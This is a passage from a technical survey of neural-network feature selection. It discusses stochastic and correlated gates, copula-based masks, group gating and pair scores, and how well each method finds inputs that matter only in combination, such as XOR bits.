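2. After each pass through the data, rescale every hidden unit so that its incoming weights have length 1, and multiply its outgoing weight by the old length. This leaves the predictions unchanged and makes the units comparable.
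3. Gradually remove the units with the smallest outgoing weights, until 128 remain.
4. Then score each input by the length of its weights into the remaining units, and gradually remove the lowest-scoring inputs until k remain.

In the XOR experiment, training lasted 300 passes. Units began to disappear after 75 passes and inputs only after 180, which gave some units time to learn the combination first. With 15 inputs, the resulting network usually predicted better than one trained on the relevant inputs alone. On five real datasets, the method matched or exceeded the best full-size network. In image segmentation, for example, it raised accuracy from 96.9% to 98.4% with 364 weights instead of 6,656.

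The XOR test of the remedy had only 10 to 12 irrelevant inputs, and the user had to supply k. The test is good evidence for removing inputs late, but it doesn't show that the method works with hundreds of irrelevant inputs, where random restarts failed.

### Two-bit XOR and the second chance

Gates do much better when only two inputs interact. In *Feature selection using Stochastic Gates*, the target was the XOR of two fair bits, and the other inputs were irrelevant fair bits. Yamada and colleagues generated 1,500 examples, kept 70% for testing and repeated the experiment 20 times for each number of inputs. The tree-based methods and the two kinds of random gate, clipped normal and Hard Concrete, typically ranked the two relevant bits first, while the lasso, a linear classifier and two neural networks with penalties on their input weights did not. The clipped normal gates gave the most stable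 ranking.

This agrees with the table above, where two clipped normal gates open at any λ for which keeping both inputs is worthwhile. It doesn't test combinations of five or six inputs. (Benchmarks of many neural selection methods on XOR come in a later section.)

Another of their tests appears to involve interactions but is easier. One term of the target is the sign of X₄X₅ − 0.2, with both inputs uniform between 0 and 1. The product can't exceed 0.2 when X₄ is below 0.2, but exceeds it 80% of the time when X₄ is 1. Each input is informative by itself, so its gate receives a useful gradient even before the network has learned the interaction.

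Noise can reopen a gate that training closed by mistake, giving the input what Yamada and colleagues call a "second chance". In their linear regression, each relevant input helps by itself. But reopening the gate of an input that matters only in combination helps only if its partners' gates are open in the same draws.

Suppose a gate in a product of ±1 inputs has fallen to μ = −0.2. If its only partner is fully open, training reopens the gate at any λ below 0.63. If both gates are at −0.2, λ must be below 0.09 for them to reopen, and if three interacting gates are all at −0.2, it must be below 0.011. Noise therefore works well against the accidental closure of one gate but poorly once a whole combination has closed.

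### Several sets of gates

Guan, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Enhanced Exploration in Neural Feature Selection for Deep Click-Through Rate Prediction Models*, describe a related problem that they call "gating overfitting". The network's weights adapt to the current state of the gates. By the time the gradient would close a gate, the network may depend so much on that gate's input that closing it raises the error. To make the effect visible, they trained the gates at a tenth of the normal learning rate, which gave the weights more time to adapt. The inputs selected this way predicted much worse.

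Their remedy is to train several sets of gates with one shared network. Each gate is exactly 0 or 1, depending on the sign of a trainable number. For each batch, the method picks one set at random and updates only that set and the network. All the sets soon keep the clearly useful inputs. When the sets differ on an input, the network continues to train on batches with and without it, so it can't adapt fully to either state. At the end, the analyst averages the sets, takes a vote across them, or briefly retrains a model on the inputs each set selects and keeps the best.

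Guan and colleagues tested the method on the Avazu and Criteo advertising datasets with three types of model. These are the average AUCs on Avazu over five runs, where the task was to choose 6 of 22 fields:

| Model | All fields | One set of gates | One set with random noise | Several sets, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCN | 0.787 | 0.776 | 0.773 | 0.782 |
| AutoInt | 0.788 | 0.779 | 0.773 | 0.782 |
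| DeepFM | 0.780 | 0.756 | 0.766 | 0.776 |

On Criteo, where the task was to choose 19 of 39 fields, the gains over one set were smaller, between 0.001 and 0.003. Results also varied less between runs. Five sets did about as well as ten. Training the gates on separate data didn't help, and neither did freezing the network's weights while the gates changed.

Gates with random noise did worse than ordinary gates in five of the six comparisons. This may not contradict the case for giving inputs a second chance, because the noisy gates used a temperature of 0.001 or lower. At that temperature, almost every draw is very close to 0 or 1 and has practically no slope. A gate that starts near the middle gets a noticeable gradient in fewer than 1% of draws, compared with 68% for a clipped normal gate at its starting value. Guan and colleagues report similar results with other temperature schedules,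 but they didn't test clipped normal noise.

The method could help with interactions, because it tries different combinations in different sets. Each gate starts open with probability 0.8, so all five gates of a five-way product start open together in 33% of sets, and the chance that this happens in at least one of five sets is 86%. If only one set ends up with the combination, a vote across sets can discard it, whereas keeping the best set after retraining would preserve it. The advertising experiments can't confirm that the method helps, because nobody knows which of their fields matter only in combination.

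### Ranking by individual association

Krishnamoorthy (2026), in *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data*, proves that ranking inputs by their individual association with the target, as filters do, suppresses pairs that matter only jointly. The result concerns pairs in which each input alone provides less than a small amount ε of information about the target, while the two together provide much more. It assumes that each input's score has the form

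score = g(I(X; Y)) × w,

where w is a fixed positive weight and g is a continuous function that never decreases and satisfies g(0) = 0.

Since I(X; Y) is below ε and g never decreases, the score is at most g(ε) × w. Since g is continuous and g(0) = 0, this bound approaches 0 as ε does. The score doesn't depend on the information in the pair, so a stronger joint effect doesn't raise it.

An input with a score near zero can still be selected, because selection also depends on how the other inputs score. Suppose a filter keeps the top 50 of 1,000 inputs, of which two are XOR bits and the rest are noise. In a finite sample, the XOR bits rank no better than the noise, so each has a 5% chance of being kept, and both are kept in about one in 400 samples.

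Krishnamoorthy adds a second result for methods that describe data by yes-or-no patterns, such as "both biomarkers are high". A pattern can't carry more information than the inputs it is built from, and it often carries less. For the XOR bits, the pattern "both are 1" carries only 0.31 bits, while the pair carries 1 bit. Scoring pairs directly, which a later section covers, can detect inputs that matter only as a pair, but it misses a three-way XOR because every pair also carries 0 bits.

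Whether a ranking of individual inputs finds the relevant ones also depends on the measure of association. An experiment in *PACE* (2026) used 100 independent normal inputs, 512 examples and a target equal to X₁X₂ plus noise. Ranking by ordinary correlation placed both relevant inputs in the top ten in only 8 of 80 repetitions. Distance correlation, which also detects non-linear dependence, did so in 69, and HSIC, another general measure of dependence, did so in all 80.

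The general measures detect X₁ because it is not independent of the target. Knowing X₁ doesn't change the target's average, but the target varies more when X₁ is large. With ±1 inputs, as with the XOR bits, the target's variability no longer depends on X₁, so no measure of individual association can detect X₁.

Krishnamoorthy's result applies directly to filters, because a filter's score depends only on one input and the target. It also applies to hybrid methods to the extent that they rely on a filter. MAFS, described earlier, uses a filter's scores to set the penalty on each input, so an XOR bit can start with a larger penalty.

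Trained gates don't satisfy the assumption, because their gradients also depend on the other gates and on what the network has learned. An input's gate can have a strong gradient even if the input has no individual association with the target, provided its partners' gates are open and the network has begun to compute the combination. This is how Yamada and colleagues' gates could find the XOR bits.

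Early in training, however, the network hasn't learned the combination, and inputs that are informative on their own have an advantage. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, analyse a network without gates whose target is the XOR of two inputs. A third input plays no part in the rule but agrees with the target in most examples. They prove that the network learns the third input first, at an exponential rate. As the network's predictions improve, the errors that drive learning shrink, and the XOR signal remains weak.

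If the share of examples in which the third input disagrees with the target falls fast enough as the number of inputs grows, the network learns to rely almost entirely on the third input. It is then right on nearly all examples where that input agrees with the target and wrong on nearly all the others. This happens even when there is about enough data to learn XOR without the third input. If the share stays constant, preliminary evidence suggests that the network eventually learns XOR too but continues to use the third input.

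A penalty on the gates could make this bias permanent. While the network relies on the third input, the two XOR inputs barely reduce the error, so the penalty can close their gates before the network learns to combine them. The third input would then end up with a high score even though the rule doesn't use it, and the two XOR inputs, which determine the target, would score zero.

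## Methods that make the gates depend on one another

Independent gates are poorly suited to features that duplicate each other or that are informative only in combination. If two features are copies, the best pattern is to open exactly one of their gates, but if the target is the XOR of two bits, both gates have to be open at once. Several methods therefore draw the gates jointly, so that the state of one gate changes the probability that another is open.

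### Drawing correlated gates

The usual tool is a copula, a joint distribution of random numbers that are each uniform between 0 and 1. It separates how often each gate opens from how the gates depend on one another. The Gaussian copula takes the dependence from correlated normal variables:

1. Draw one normal number qᵢ per gate, with mean 0, variance 1 and a chosen correlation matrix R.
2. Convert each to uᵢ = Φ(qᵢ), which is uniform between 0 and 1.
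3. Open gate i if uᵢ is greater than 1 − pᵢ.

Because each uᵢ is uniform, gate i opens with probability pᵢ whatever R is.

Suppose the gates have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.4, and the normal variables have a correlation of 0.8. If two independent normal draws are 0.5 and −1, then q₁ = 0.5 and q₂ = 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × (−1) = −0.2, where 0.6 is √(1 − 0.8²). Applying the normal CDF gives u₁ = 0.69 and u₂ = 0.42. A gate opens when its u exceeds one minus its probability, so gate 1 opens (0.69 > 0.3) and gate 2 stays closed (0.42 < 0.6).

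If each gate is open half the time, the chance that both are open is ¼ + arcsin(ρ)/(2π), where ρ is the correlation of the normal variables. At ρ = 0.8, both gates are open in about 40% of draws, neither in about 40%, and exactly one in about 20%.

Step 3 is a sudden jump, so gradient descent can't use it. *Relaxed Multivariate Bernoulli Distribution and Its Applications to Deep Generative Models* (Wang and Yin, 2020) instead puts the correlated uᵢ into the formula for a Concrete gate, which changes smoothly. The networks in the paper were trained to compress images into short binary codes, not to select inputs. Codes with correlated bits fitted handwritten digits and letters better than codes with independent bits at all three lengths tested, and the gain was largest for the shortest code, 20 bits.

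### What the sign of the correlation does

The effect of correlated gates depends on how the inputs share information. Let p and q be the probabilities of two gates and r the probability that both are open. Only gate 1 is open in p − r of the draws and only gate 2 in q − r. If the network can tell which gates are open, the average information it receives about the target is

p I(X₁; Y) + q I(X₂; Y) + r × (interaction information).

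With p and q fixed, the correlation between gates affects only r. Gates therefore provide more information by opening together when synergy exceeds redundancy, and by excluding one another when redundancy exceeds synergy. The following results are for the two standard examples, with each gate open half the time.

| Correlation ρ | Both open | Exactly one open | Neither open | Bits received, copies | Bits received, XOR |
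|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| −0.8 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The sign of the correlation between gates also changes what a score means. If two gates are never open together, their probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so two copies of an input have to split the credit. Scores of 0.5 and 0.5 then mean that either input will do, much as in a SuSiE credible set. If two gates always open together, both scores can rise to 1, and scores of 0.5 mean that the network has the shared information only half the time. Exclusive gates suit an analyst who wants the smallest sufficient set of inputs, while gates that open together suit one who wants to know which inputs are informative.

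Positive correlation between the gates can make the network keep both copies of a feature, as a small calculation shows. Suppose the network can predict perfectly from either copy, so it fails only when both gates are closed, and each gate is currently open with probability 0.9. The table gives the rate at which the error falls as one gate's probability rises. Training raises that probability only if the rate exceeds the penalty λ.

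| Correlation ρ | Fall in error per unit of probability |
|---|---|
| −0.9 | practically 0 |
| 0 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.38 |

At λ = 0.2, only the positively correlated gates keep rising. They tend to drop both copies at the same time, so opening them further still helps. When the gates are independent, the second copy is nearly always present if the first is missing, so opening the first gate further hardly helps.

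But this effect is fragile. If one gate stays at 0.9 while the other drops to 0.8, the rate for the second falls from 0.38 to 0.11, below the penalty, and the second gate starts to close. The first is now open in almost every draw where the second is, so the second copy rarely adds anything. Positive correlation allows both copies to score high but doesn't guarantee that they will, because the penalty is still λ for one open gate and 2λ for two.

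### SEFS: gates that follow the correlation of the inputs

*Self-Supervision Enhanced Feature Selection with Correlated Gates* (Lee, Imrie and van der Schaar, 2022) presents SEFS, a method designed for medicine and biology, where labelled samples are scarce and inputs are often strongly correlated. In the first phase of training, the network sees only part of each unlabelled sample and solves pretext tasks, which are tasks whose answers are already in the data, such as restoring hidden values. The second phase fine-tunes the network on labelled samples to find the inputs relevant to the target. In both phases, SEFS draws correlated gates that reflect the correlation structure of the inputs, so strongly correlated inputs tend to be hidden together.

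In the first phase, correlating the gates makes the pretext tasks harder. *Self-supervised Learning for Tabular Data*, a set of reading notes on such methods, explains that this prevents the network from relying on trivial relationships between inputs. Suppose two inputs have a correlation of 0.99. If the network has to restore one and can see the other, it can copy it and miss only 2% of the variance. If the gates are independent and each is open half the time, the second input is visible in 50% of the draws that hide the first. If the normal variables behind the gates also have a correlation of 0.99, it is visible in only 4.5% of those draws, so the network usually has to use less obvious relationships.

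In the second phase, the correlation between gates affects the scores. The gates for two copies of an input are positively correlated, although negative correlation would give the network the most information during training. But a draw that hides both copies shows what the model loses without the information they share, so the rule is better suited to finding every informative input than to finding the smallest set.

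Two inputs can be redundant whether their correlation is positive or negative. In Kohavi and John's five-input problem, X₄ is the negation of X₂, so the two are perfect substitutes with a correlation of −1. If their gates had the same correlation, one would be closed whenever the other was open, and a network trained to restore X₂ could then recover it from X₄. A method that copies the signed correlations to the gates would therefore behave differently if one of two columns of employment rates were recoded as unemployment rates, even though the data would hold the same information.

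Lee and colleagues report that, on several real datasets, the inputs SEFS selects give better predictions than those selected by leading methods when labels are few and correlations are high. These datasets include clinical data and omics data (large-scale measurements of genes, proteins and similar molecules). Their published code demonstrates SEFS on an artificial dataset called Block-Structured Noisy Two-Moons. The two moons are classes of points that form interlocking crescents in the plane, so no straight line separates them.

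Pre-training on unlabelled samples may also improve predictions, so any improvement from the whole method can't be credited to the gates alone. The fairest test of correlated gates compares the method with an otherwise identical version whose gates are independent.

### A copula for each example

Peng, Fang and Li (2023), in *Copula for Instance-wise Feature Selection and Ranking*, ran such a test on a method that chooses inputs separately for each example. As in L2X and INVASE, a selector network produces the mask for a predictor network. The correlation matrix doesn't come from the data. The selector computes a new one for every example:

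1. From its hidden layer, the selector computes a score αᵢ for each input, a matrix L and a noise level σ.
2. It forms LLᵀ + σ²I, where I is the identity matrix, and rescales the result to a correlation matrix R. This construction ensures that R is valid.
3. The sampler draws normal variables with correlation R and converts them to uniform numbers uᵢ.
4. The sampler puts each uᵢ into the formula for a Concrete gate, with αᵢ in place of log α, and rounds the result to 0 or 1.

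A second version keeps exactly k inputs per example. It gives each input the key uᵢ^(1/αᵢ) and selects the inputs with the k largest keys, again with a smooth approximation for training. If the u's are independent, it can select any input but is more likely to select one with a larger α. If the u's are all equal, it always selects the inputs with the k largest α's. Strong positive correlation between all the inputs therefore makes the selection less random.

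Whether gates can exclude one another depends on the activation function that produces L. Peng and colleagues describe it as tanh in their main text and as ReLU in their supplement. Tanh allows L to have negative entries, as in Wang and Yin's original. With ReLU, neither L nor R can have negative entries, so the method could learn to open gates together but never to select only one of two copies.

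The main test has 100 normally distributed inputs, and the correlation between inputs i and j is 0.5^|i−j|. This correlation is moderate, since the other inputs explain about 40% of an input's variance. The target follows one of six rules. In the last three, the sign of x₁₁ determines which of two rules applies to each example. The table compares the method with the same method without the copula.

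| Rule for the target | Relevant inputs found, copula | Relevant inputs found, no copula | Irrelevant share of selections, copula | Irrelevant share of selections, no copula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product of two inputs | 100% | 75% | 0% | 18% |
| Sum of squares | 100% | 96% | 0% | 17% |
| Four separate effects | 100% | 100% | 0% | 78% |
| Product or squares | 92% | 49% | 42% | 84% |
| Product or four effects | 91% | 67% | 42% | 49% |
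| Squares or four effects | 90% | 50% | 44% | 46% |

The copula version found at least as many relevant inputs on every rule and made fewer false selections. The improvement is large, but Peng and colleagues give no margins of error, and about four in ten selections were still wrong on the last three rules. With 11 independent inputs, the advantage is less consistent. For the sum of squares, the copula version found 86% of the relevant inputs, while INVASE, which uses independent gates, found all of them.

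The result for the product is the most interesting for interactions, but it doesn't separate them from correlation. The two inputs in the product are also neighbours with a correlation of 0.5, so the copula could have helped with either the interaction or the correlation. The test with 100 independent inputs doesn't resolve this, because the copula method and INVASE both found the two inputs every time.

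On handwritten digits, the copula raised accuracy from 86.9% to 91.8% with 10 pixels per image, and from 92.7% to 93.8% with 40. Accuracy is weaker evidence here, because masks that vary between examples can encode the label, as Jethani and colleagues showed for L2X and INVASE. The copula gives the selector another way to do this. If its matrix differs between digits, so does which pixels appear together, and a predictor trained alongside the selector can learn to recognise the digit from that pattern. Peng and colleagues plotted the learned matrices and found that those for 0s and 1s formed separate clusters, while those for 4s, 7s and 9s lay close together. They take this as a sign that the matrix captures the character of the inputs, but these differences could also reveal the digit to the predictor.

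Factorising the correlation matrix is also slow, because the time grows with the cube of the number of inputs. Ten times as many inputs take about a thousand times as long. Peng and colleagues describe the SEFS paper's shortcut of ignoring weak correlations, clustering the inputs and drawing the gates for each cluster separately. The time then grows only in proportion to the number of inputs, provided the largest cluster doesn't grow.

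### Masks with a learned covariance

In *Differentiable Feature Selection, a Reparameterization Approach*, Donà and Gallinari (2021) choose a few pixels from which a network can reconstruct the whole image. They learn the distribution of a mask that is the same for every example. One application is deciding where to place a limited number of temperature sensors.

The mask is sigmoid((Wz + b)/τ), where z is a short vector of independent normal random numbers, W and b are trainable, and τ is a temperature. Pixels that use the same entries of z become correlated, and WWᵀ is the covariance of Wz + b. Since the entries of W can be positive or negative, training can make two pixels appear together or exclude each other. Stretching and clipping the mask, as in a Hard Concrete gate, lets its values reach exactly zero. In a second version, small networks generate W and b from the random numbers.

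The comparison with an independent mask uses the same reconstruction network and the same kind of noise. These are the average squared errors on images of digits, maps of surface temperature from a climate simulation, and photographs of faces:

| Images | Pixels kept | Independent mask | Learned covariance | Covariance from a network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 20 | 3.67 | 3.22 | 2.15 |
| Digits | 50 | 1.41 | 1.33 | 1.06 |
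| Climate | 100 | 1.44 | 1.11 | 1.78 |
| Climate | 300 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Faces | 100 | 7.1 | 3.11 | 2.81 |
| Faces | 300 | 1.87 | 1.50 | 1.46 |

The directly learned covariance beat the independent mask in all nine of Donà and Gallinari's comparisons, and the version with extra networks beat it in eight. Images suit correlated masks because a pixel's neighbours are often close substitutes for it. For digits, the independent masks spread a low probability over the whole centre of the image, with little difference between pixels, while the correlated masks concentrated on fewer pixels.

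Correlation may not explain all of the improvement. The independent mask draws one random number for each pixel, whereas the correlated masks draw far fewer, and Donà and Gallinari argue that this smaller space is easier to explore. The benefit also carried over only partly to another task. When they trained new networks to classify digits from the selected pixels, the mask with a directly learned covariance had a lower average error than the independent mask at 20, 30 and 50 pixels. The version with extra networks had a higher average error than the independent mask at 30 and 50 pixels (6.5% against 5.3% at 50).

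After training, the method keeps the pixels with the highest individual probabilities and discards the covariance, which can undo the benefit of learning it. Suppose training has made the gates of two duplicate inputs mutually exclusive, with each open half the time, while the gate of an unrelated, weaker input is open 60% of the time. One duplicate is always present during training, but ranking by individual probability puts both below the weaker input. Gates drawn jointly also need a joint selection rule, such as keeping the most probable whole mask.

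### One gate for a whole group

Inputs can't drift apart if they share a gate. Lifshitz, Lindenbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Feature Selection Through Group Discovery*, propose GroupFS, which sorts the inputs into C groups while it trains one stochastic gate per group. Let Mᵢⱼ be the degree to which input i belongs to group j, and zⱼ the gate of that group. The gate that multiplies input i is then

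ẑᵢ = Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ zⱼ.

At first an input can belong partly to several groups. As a temperature falls during training, each row of M approaches a single 1 among zeros, and the input takes the gate of its group. The method doesn't use a target. Its loss has three terms:

- The first rewards inputs that vary smoothly, meaning that similar examples have similar values. GroupFS recalculates which examples are similar from the gated inputs in each batch.
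- The second encourages similar inputs to join the same group, and includes a penalty that keeps the groups distinct.
- The third penalises open groups. For each group it multiplies the probability that the gate is open by the share of inputs in the group.

The penalty for a group of five inputs is therefore five times that for a single input. But each member also adds to the smoothness reward, so the loss doesn't discourage redundancy. GroupFS keeps or drops all the copies of an input together.

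Lifshitz and colleagues tested this on their own version of two moons with 20 inputs. Five are noisy versions of the horizontal coordinate, five of the vertical one, and ten are pure noise. GroupFS separated the two informative groups from the noise at every within-group correlation they tried, from 0.6 to 1. The number of groups affected the results more than the correlation did. With only two groups, noise inputs had to be grouped with informative ones. With more groups than necessary, GroupFS still selected the right inputs but split the informative groups into smaller ones.

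The correct answer in this test is all ten informative inputs. But at a correlation of 1, one input from each group would carry the same information as all ten, and a method that found only those two would appear to miss 80% of the relevant inputs. On the MADELON variant described earlier, Yamada and colleagues counted their gates' small selection as a success. The two tests score the handling of copies in opposite ways, so a good result on one is little evidence of how a method would do on the other.

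Lifshitz and colleagues tested GroupFS on nine real datasets, measuring how well clusters formed from the selected inputs matched the known classes. It came first or tied for first on six. On images of noisy 3s and 8s, it reached 83.3%, compared with 77.3% for the next best method and 72.6% with all the pixels. On two datasets, using every input worked best.

The comparison somewhat favours GroupFS, because every method kept the number of inputs at which GroupFS was most accurate. In a second comparison, the number of inputs for each competing method was chosen from several options, and GroupFS again came first on six datasets. Both comparisons used class labels to set the number of inputs, although GroupFS itself does not need labels.

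The groups can be easier to interpret than individual scores. In data on 395 students, the top group contained daily and weekly alcohol consumption, and the third contained the parents' education and the mother's job. The groups' ranking doesn't measure importance for exam results, because GroupFS didn't use those results. Clusters based on the top three groups matched who passed and failed mathematics in only 61% of cases.

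### Do correlated gates capture interactions?

Descriptions of these methods often make correlation sound like interaction. For instance, Lifshitz and colleagues motivate GroupFS with features that "act together", such as neighbouring pixels and functionally coupled genes, which vary together but need not interact.

The XOR bits are independent, so gates that copy the correlation of the inputs are independent too, and SEFS has no advantage over ordinary gates in finding the pair. Nothing leads GroupFS to put the two bits in one group, because they are not similar and it has no target from which to learn that they belong together.

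Gates with a learned correlation could do better. For two XOR bits, the network gets more information as the chance that both gates are open increases, so training can lower the loss by making them open together. The same holds for larger combinations. If three gates are each open half the time, all three are open in 12.5% of draws when they are independent, and in about 35% when each pair of underlying normal variables has a correlation of 0.8.

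In the extreme case, all k inputs of a product of ±1 values share one gate with probability p. If the network has already learned the product, the expected loss is

1 − p + λkp.

This falls as p rises whenever λ is below 1/k, which is exactly when keeping all k inputs is worth the penalty. With five inputs and λ = 0.1, a shared gate opens from any starting value, while five independent gates that start at 0.5 all close. The gain depends on grouping the right inputs, and similarity between inputs doesn't show which ones belong together. Imrie, Norcliffe and colleagues instead look for groups that are predictive together in *Composite Feature Selection Using Deep Ensembles*, which is closer to what is needed when inputs matter in combination.

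Even a gate correlation learned from the target does not measure interaction. It affects the average information only through the interaction information, in which synergy and redundancy can cancel. They cancel in the earlier example, where each input has one copied bit and one XOR bit, so the network receives the same amount of information on average whether the gates open together, exclude one another or open independently. Training therefore does not push the gates toward any correlation, even though the inputs interact.

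Gates can also be positively correlated when their inputs don't interact. In the suppressor example, opening both gates together provides more information because one input helps to remove noise from the other. To find out whether two inputs interact, an analyst has to examine how the prediction changes when both inputs change, which pair scores measure.

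## Methods that score inputs jointly, in subsets or in pairs

Some methods compute the scores of all inputs in a single network, and their designers often say that this takes relations among the inputs into account. The simplest way to do it is a softmax, which turns D numbers a₁, …, a_D into gates

mᵢ = exp(aᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(aⱼ).

The gates are positive and sum to 1, so raising one lowers the others. If four gates are at 0.25 and exp(a₁) doubles, the gates become 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2. The formula shrinks the other three by the same factor however the inputs are related, whether x₂ is a copy of x₁, its partner in an XOR or pure noise. If the network gives two copies the same weight, only the sum of their gates affects the prediction, so the split between them is as arbitrary as with sigmoid gates.

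### The feature mask module

Liao, Latty and Yang (2020), in *Feature Selection Using Batch-Wise Attenuation and Feature Mask Normalization*, object that many neural selection methods "neglect the relations between features". Their feature mask module computes the gates from the data in three steps:

1. A small network turns each example in a batch into D numbers.
2. The module averages these numbers over the batch, so that all examples share the same gates.
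3. A softmax turns the averages into gates, which multiply the inputs.

After training, the module runs once over the whole training set, and the resulting gate values are the scores. The method doesn't penalize open gates, so the analyst doesn't have to choose a penalty weight λ.

The small network combines the inputs, so relations among them can influence training. But the result is still one list of D numbers, and a softmax over D freely trainable numbers could produce the same list.

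Liao and colleagues tested the module on five datasets of images, speech and text. They kept the 50 inputs with the highest scores and trained five types of classifier on them. The module did best in 22 of 25 comparisons with six other neural methods. With a random forest on handwritten digits, it reached 95.4% accuracy, compared with 93.6% for the next best method, 84.2% for 50 random pixels and 74.3% for CancelOut. Accuracy fell to 93.2% without the averaging and to 89.8% without the softmax.

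The softmax may have helped by preventing negative gates rather than by making the gates compete. Sigmoid gates are also positive but don't compete, so testing them in the same module would have separated the two effects. The datasets have no known interactions, so the results show that the selected inputs predict well together, but not that the scores reflect relations among them. In the EEG test described earlier, softmax gates ranked the most important feature next to last.

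### Gates that vary with the example or the context

In *MvFS*, Lee, Jeong and colleagues (2023) treat dependence among the scores as a flaw. They start from AdaFS, a recommender method that computes a separate set of gates for each example and rescales them to a constant sum. They argue that the rescaling creates unnecessary dependence among the fields, and that a single gate network favours patterns that occur often.

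MvFS therefore uses K sub-networks, each of which gives every field an importance. For each example, the method computes a weight between 0 and 1 for each sub-network and adds up the weighted importances. If the total for field n is Iₙ, its gate is

sₙ = ½ (1 + tanh(τ(Iₙ − l))),

where l is a threshold. The number τ grows during training and pushes the gates towards 0 or 1.

This last step handles each field separately, but each sub-network ends in a softmax, so its importances add up to 1 and one field's importance can rise only if others fall. With three sub-networks and a threshold of 0.4, at most seven fields can pass.

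MvFS had the highest AUC in all eight comparisons, across two advertising datasets and four types of model. On Avazu with a plain neural network, the AUC was 0.7823 without selection, 0.7832 with AdaFS and 0.7866 with MvFS. MvFS's advantage over AdaFS was larger for rare values, as expected from the argument about frequent patterns. However, Lee, Jeong and colleagues report this for only four fields, which they picked because AdaFS did worst on their rare values. Accuracy is also weak evidence of importance here, because gates that vary between examples can pass information about the answer to the predictor, as Jethani and colleagues showed.

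*Contextual Feature Selection with Conditional Stochastic Gates* (Sristi, Lindenbaum and colleagues, 2023) lets the gates depend only on context variables that the analyst chooses, such as a patient's age and sex. Its method, c-STG, uses the clipped normal gates of Yamada and colleagues, but a separate network computes each μ from the context. The method can therefore represent one kind of interaction, in which the context changes an input's effect. The gates are still independent given the context, so they don't show which of the other inputs interact.

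An ordinary gate can only average over contexts. Sristi and colleagues prove for linear regression that its best μ is the average of the best μ's for each context. A noiseless gate z behaves the same way. Suppose the target equals x in 70% of examples and 0 in the rest, x has variance 1 and its weight is fixed at 1. The loss, 0.7(1 − z)² + 0.3z², is lowest at z = 0.7. An input whose effect is 0.7x in every example would get the same score.

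In one of their artificial tests, a context variable with four values determined which of 25 inputs mattered. The target was 0.5x₁ + x₂ in the first context and x₁ + 0.5x₂ in the second, with negative values set to 0. The other two contexts used x₃ and x₄ in the same way. Ordinary gates explained 35% of the target's variance even when the network received the context as an extra input, while c-STG explained 87%.

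The gates of x₁ and x₂ are open in both of the first two contexts, so they show which pair matters but not which input in the pair has the larger weight. A short calculation shows that the best possible model without this information explains 87.3%, which accounts for the missing 13%. A version of c-STG that also computes a weight for each input from the context explained 99.6%.

The results on real data were mixed. c-STG predicted heart disease with 87.6% accuracy, compared with 87.9% for ordinary gates with the context as an extra input and 89.2% for the weighted version. For house prices, with location as the context, c-STG explained 40% of the variance, ordinary gates 22% and the weighted version 53%.

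### Equal scores for different interactions

A list with one number per input can't show which inputs interact. Suppose four independent inputs are −1 or 1 with equal probability, and consider two possible targets:

- A = x₁x₂ + x₃x₄
- B = x₁x₃ + x₂x₄

Swapping x₁ with x₂, or the first pair with the second, leaves A unchanged. The four inputs therefore have identical roles, so any score that doesn't depend on chance or column order must be the same for all four. B is the same formula with x₂ and x₃ exchanged, so its inputs all get that score too. For both targets, each input alone provides no information, the best gates are all open, and removing any one input raises the lowest possible squared error from 0 to 1.

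Removing two inputs at a time distinguishes the targets:

| Inputs removed | Squared error for A | Squared error for B |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ and x₂ | 1 | 2 |
| x₁ and x₃ | 2 | 1 |
| x₁ and x₄ | 2 | 2 |

When two inputs interact through their product, removing both reduces the model's performance no more than removing one, because the first removal already destroys the product. However, testing every pair takes many more models than testing each input alone, since ten inputs form 45 pairs and a thousand form 499,500.

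### A search with two networks

Wojtas and Chen (2020), in *Feature Importance Ranking for Deep Learning*, search for a good subset of s inputs without trying every subset. They train two networks, an operator and a selector. The operator predicts the target from the inputs that a mask keeps. It also receives the mask, which distinguishes a removed input from one whose value is 0. The selector receives only a mask and predicts how well the operator performs with it.

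1. Train the operator on random masks that each keep s inputs.
2. Train the selector to predict the operator's error for each mask.
3. Assemble new masks: some random ones, the best mask from the previous round, one built from the selector's gradients, and random variations on that one.
4. Train the operator on the new masks and return to step 2.

To build a mask from gradients, the method sets every entry of the mask to ½ and calculates how the selector's prediction would change with each entry. It keeps the s inputs that help most, then tries to improve the set by swapping inputs. After training, the selector's gradients at the final mask rank the chosen inputs. (The paper's formulas train the selector on the error, so the gradients need the opposite sign before a larger one can mean a more useful input.)

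The selector can represent interactions because its prediction depends on the whole mask. If m₁ to m₄ are the entries of the mask, an ideal selector predicts an explained variance of m₁m₂ + m₃m₄ for target A and m₁m₃ + m₂m₄ for target B. With only x₁ and x₂ in place, the prediction is 1 for A and 0 for B. But the ranking is the same for both targets, because the gradients are all ½ when every entry is ½ and all 1 when all inputs are in place.

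Wojtas and Chen tested the method on three artificial problems with 10 inputs and 512 training examples, where it was set to select five inputs. It selected all the relevant inputs in all five rounds of cross-validation on each problem, and gave the irrelevant ones negative scores. In one problem, a kind of XOR, the points lie around the corners of a cube whose coordinates v₀, v₁ and v₂ are each −1 or 1. The products v₀v₂ and v₁v₂ determine which of four classes a point belongs to, so no coordinate is informative alone. The method had the highest accuracy of the ten they compared, although five others also found the three relevant inputs every time.

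The problem is easier than an XOR of three bits, because any two of the coordinates supply one of the two bits that identify the class. The search is also small. A random mask with five of the ten inputs contains a given pair in 22% of cases and all three relevant inputs in 8%. In the test on handwritten digits, which kept 85 of 784 pixels, only 1.2% of random masks contain a given pair. None of the artificial problems includes near-copies of inputs, so they don't test how the search chooses between redundant inputs.

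### Integrated Hessians

Pair scores measure interactions directly. *Explaining Explanations* (Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee, 2020) derives one from Integrated Gradients, a method that explains a single prediction f(x) by comparing the example x with a baseline x′. Integrated Gradients scores input i as (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) times the average gradient of the prediction with respect to that input, taken along the line from x′ to x. FairFS uses the same formula with the gradient of the loss.

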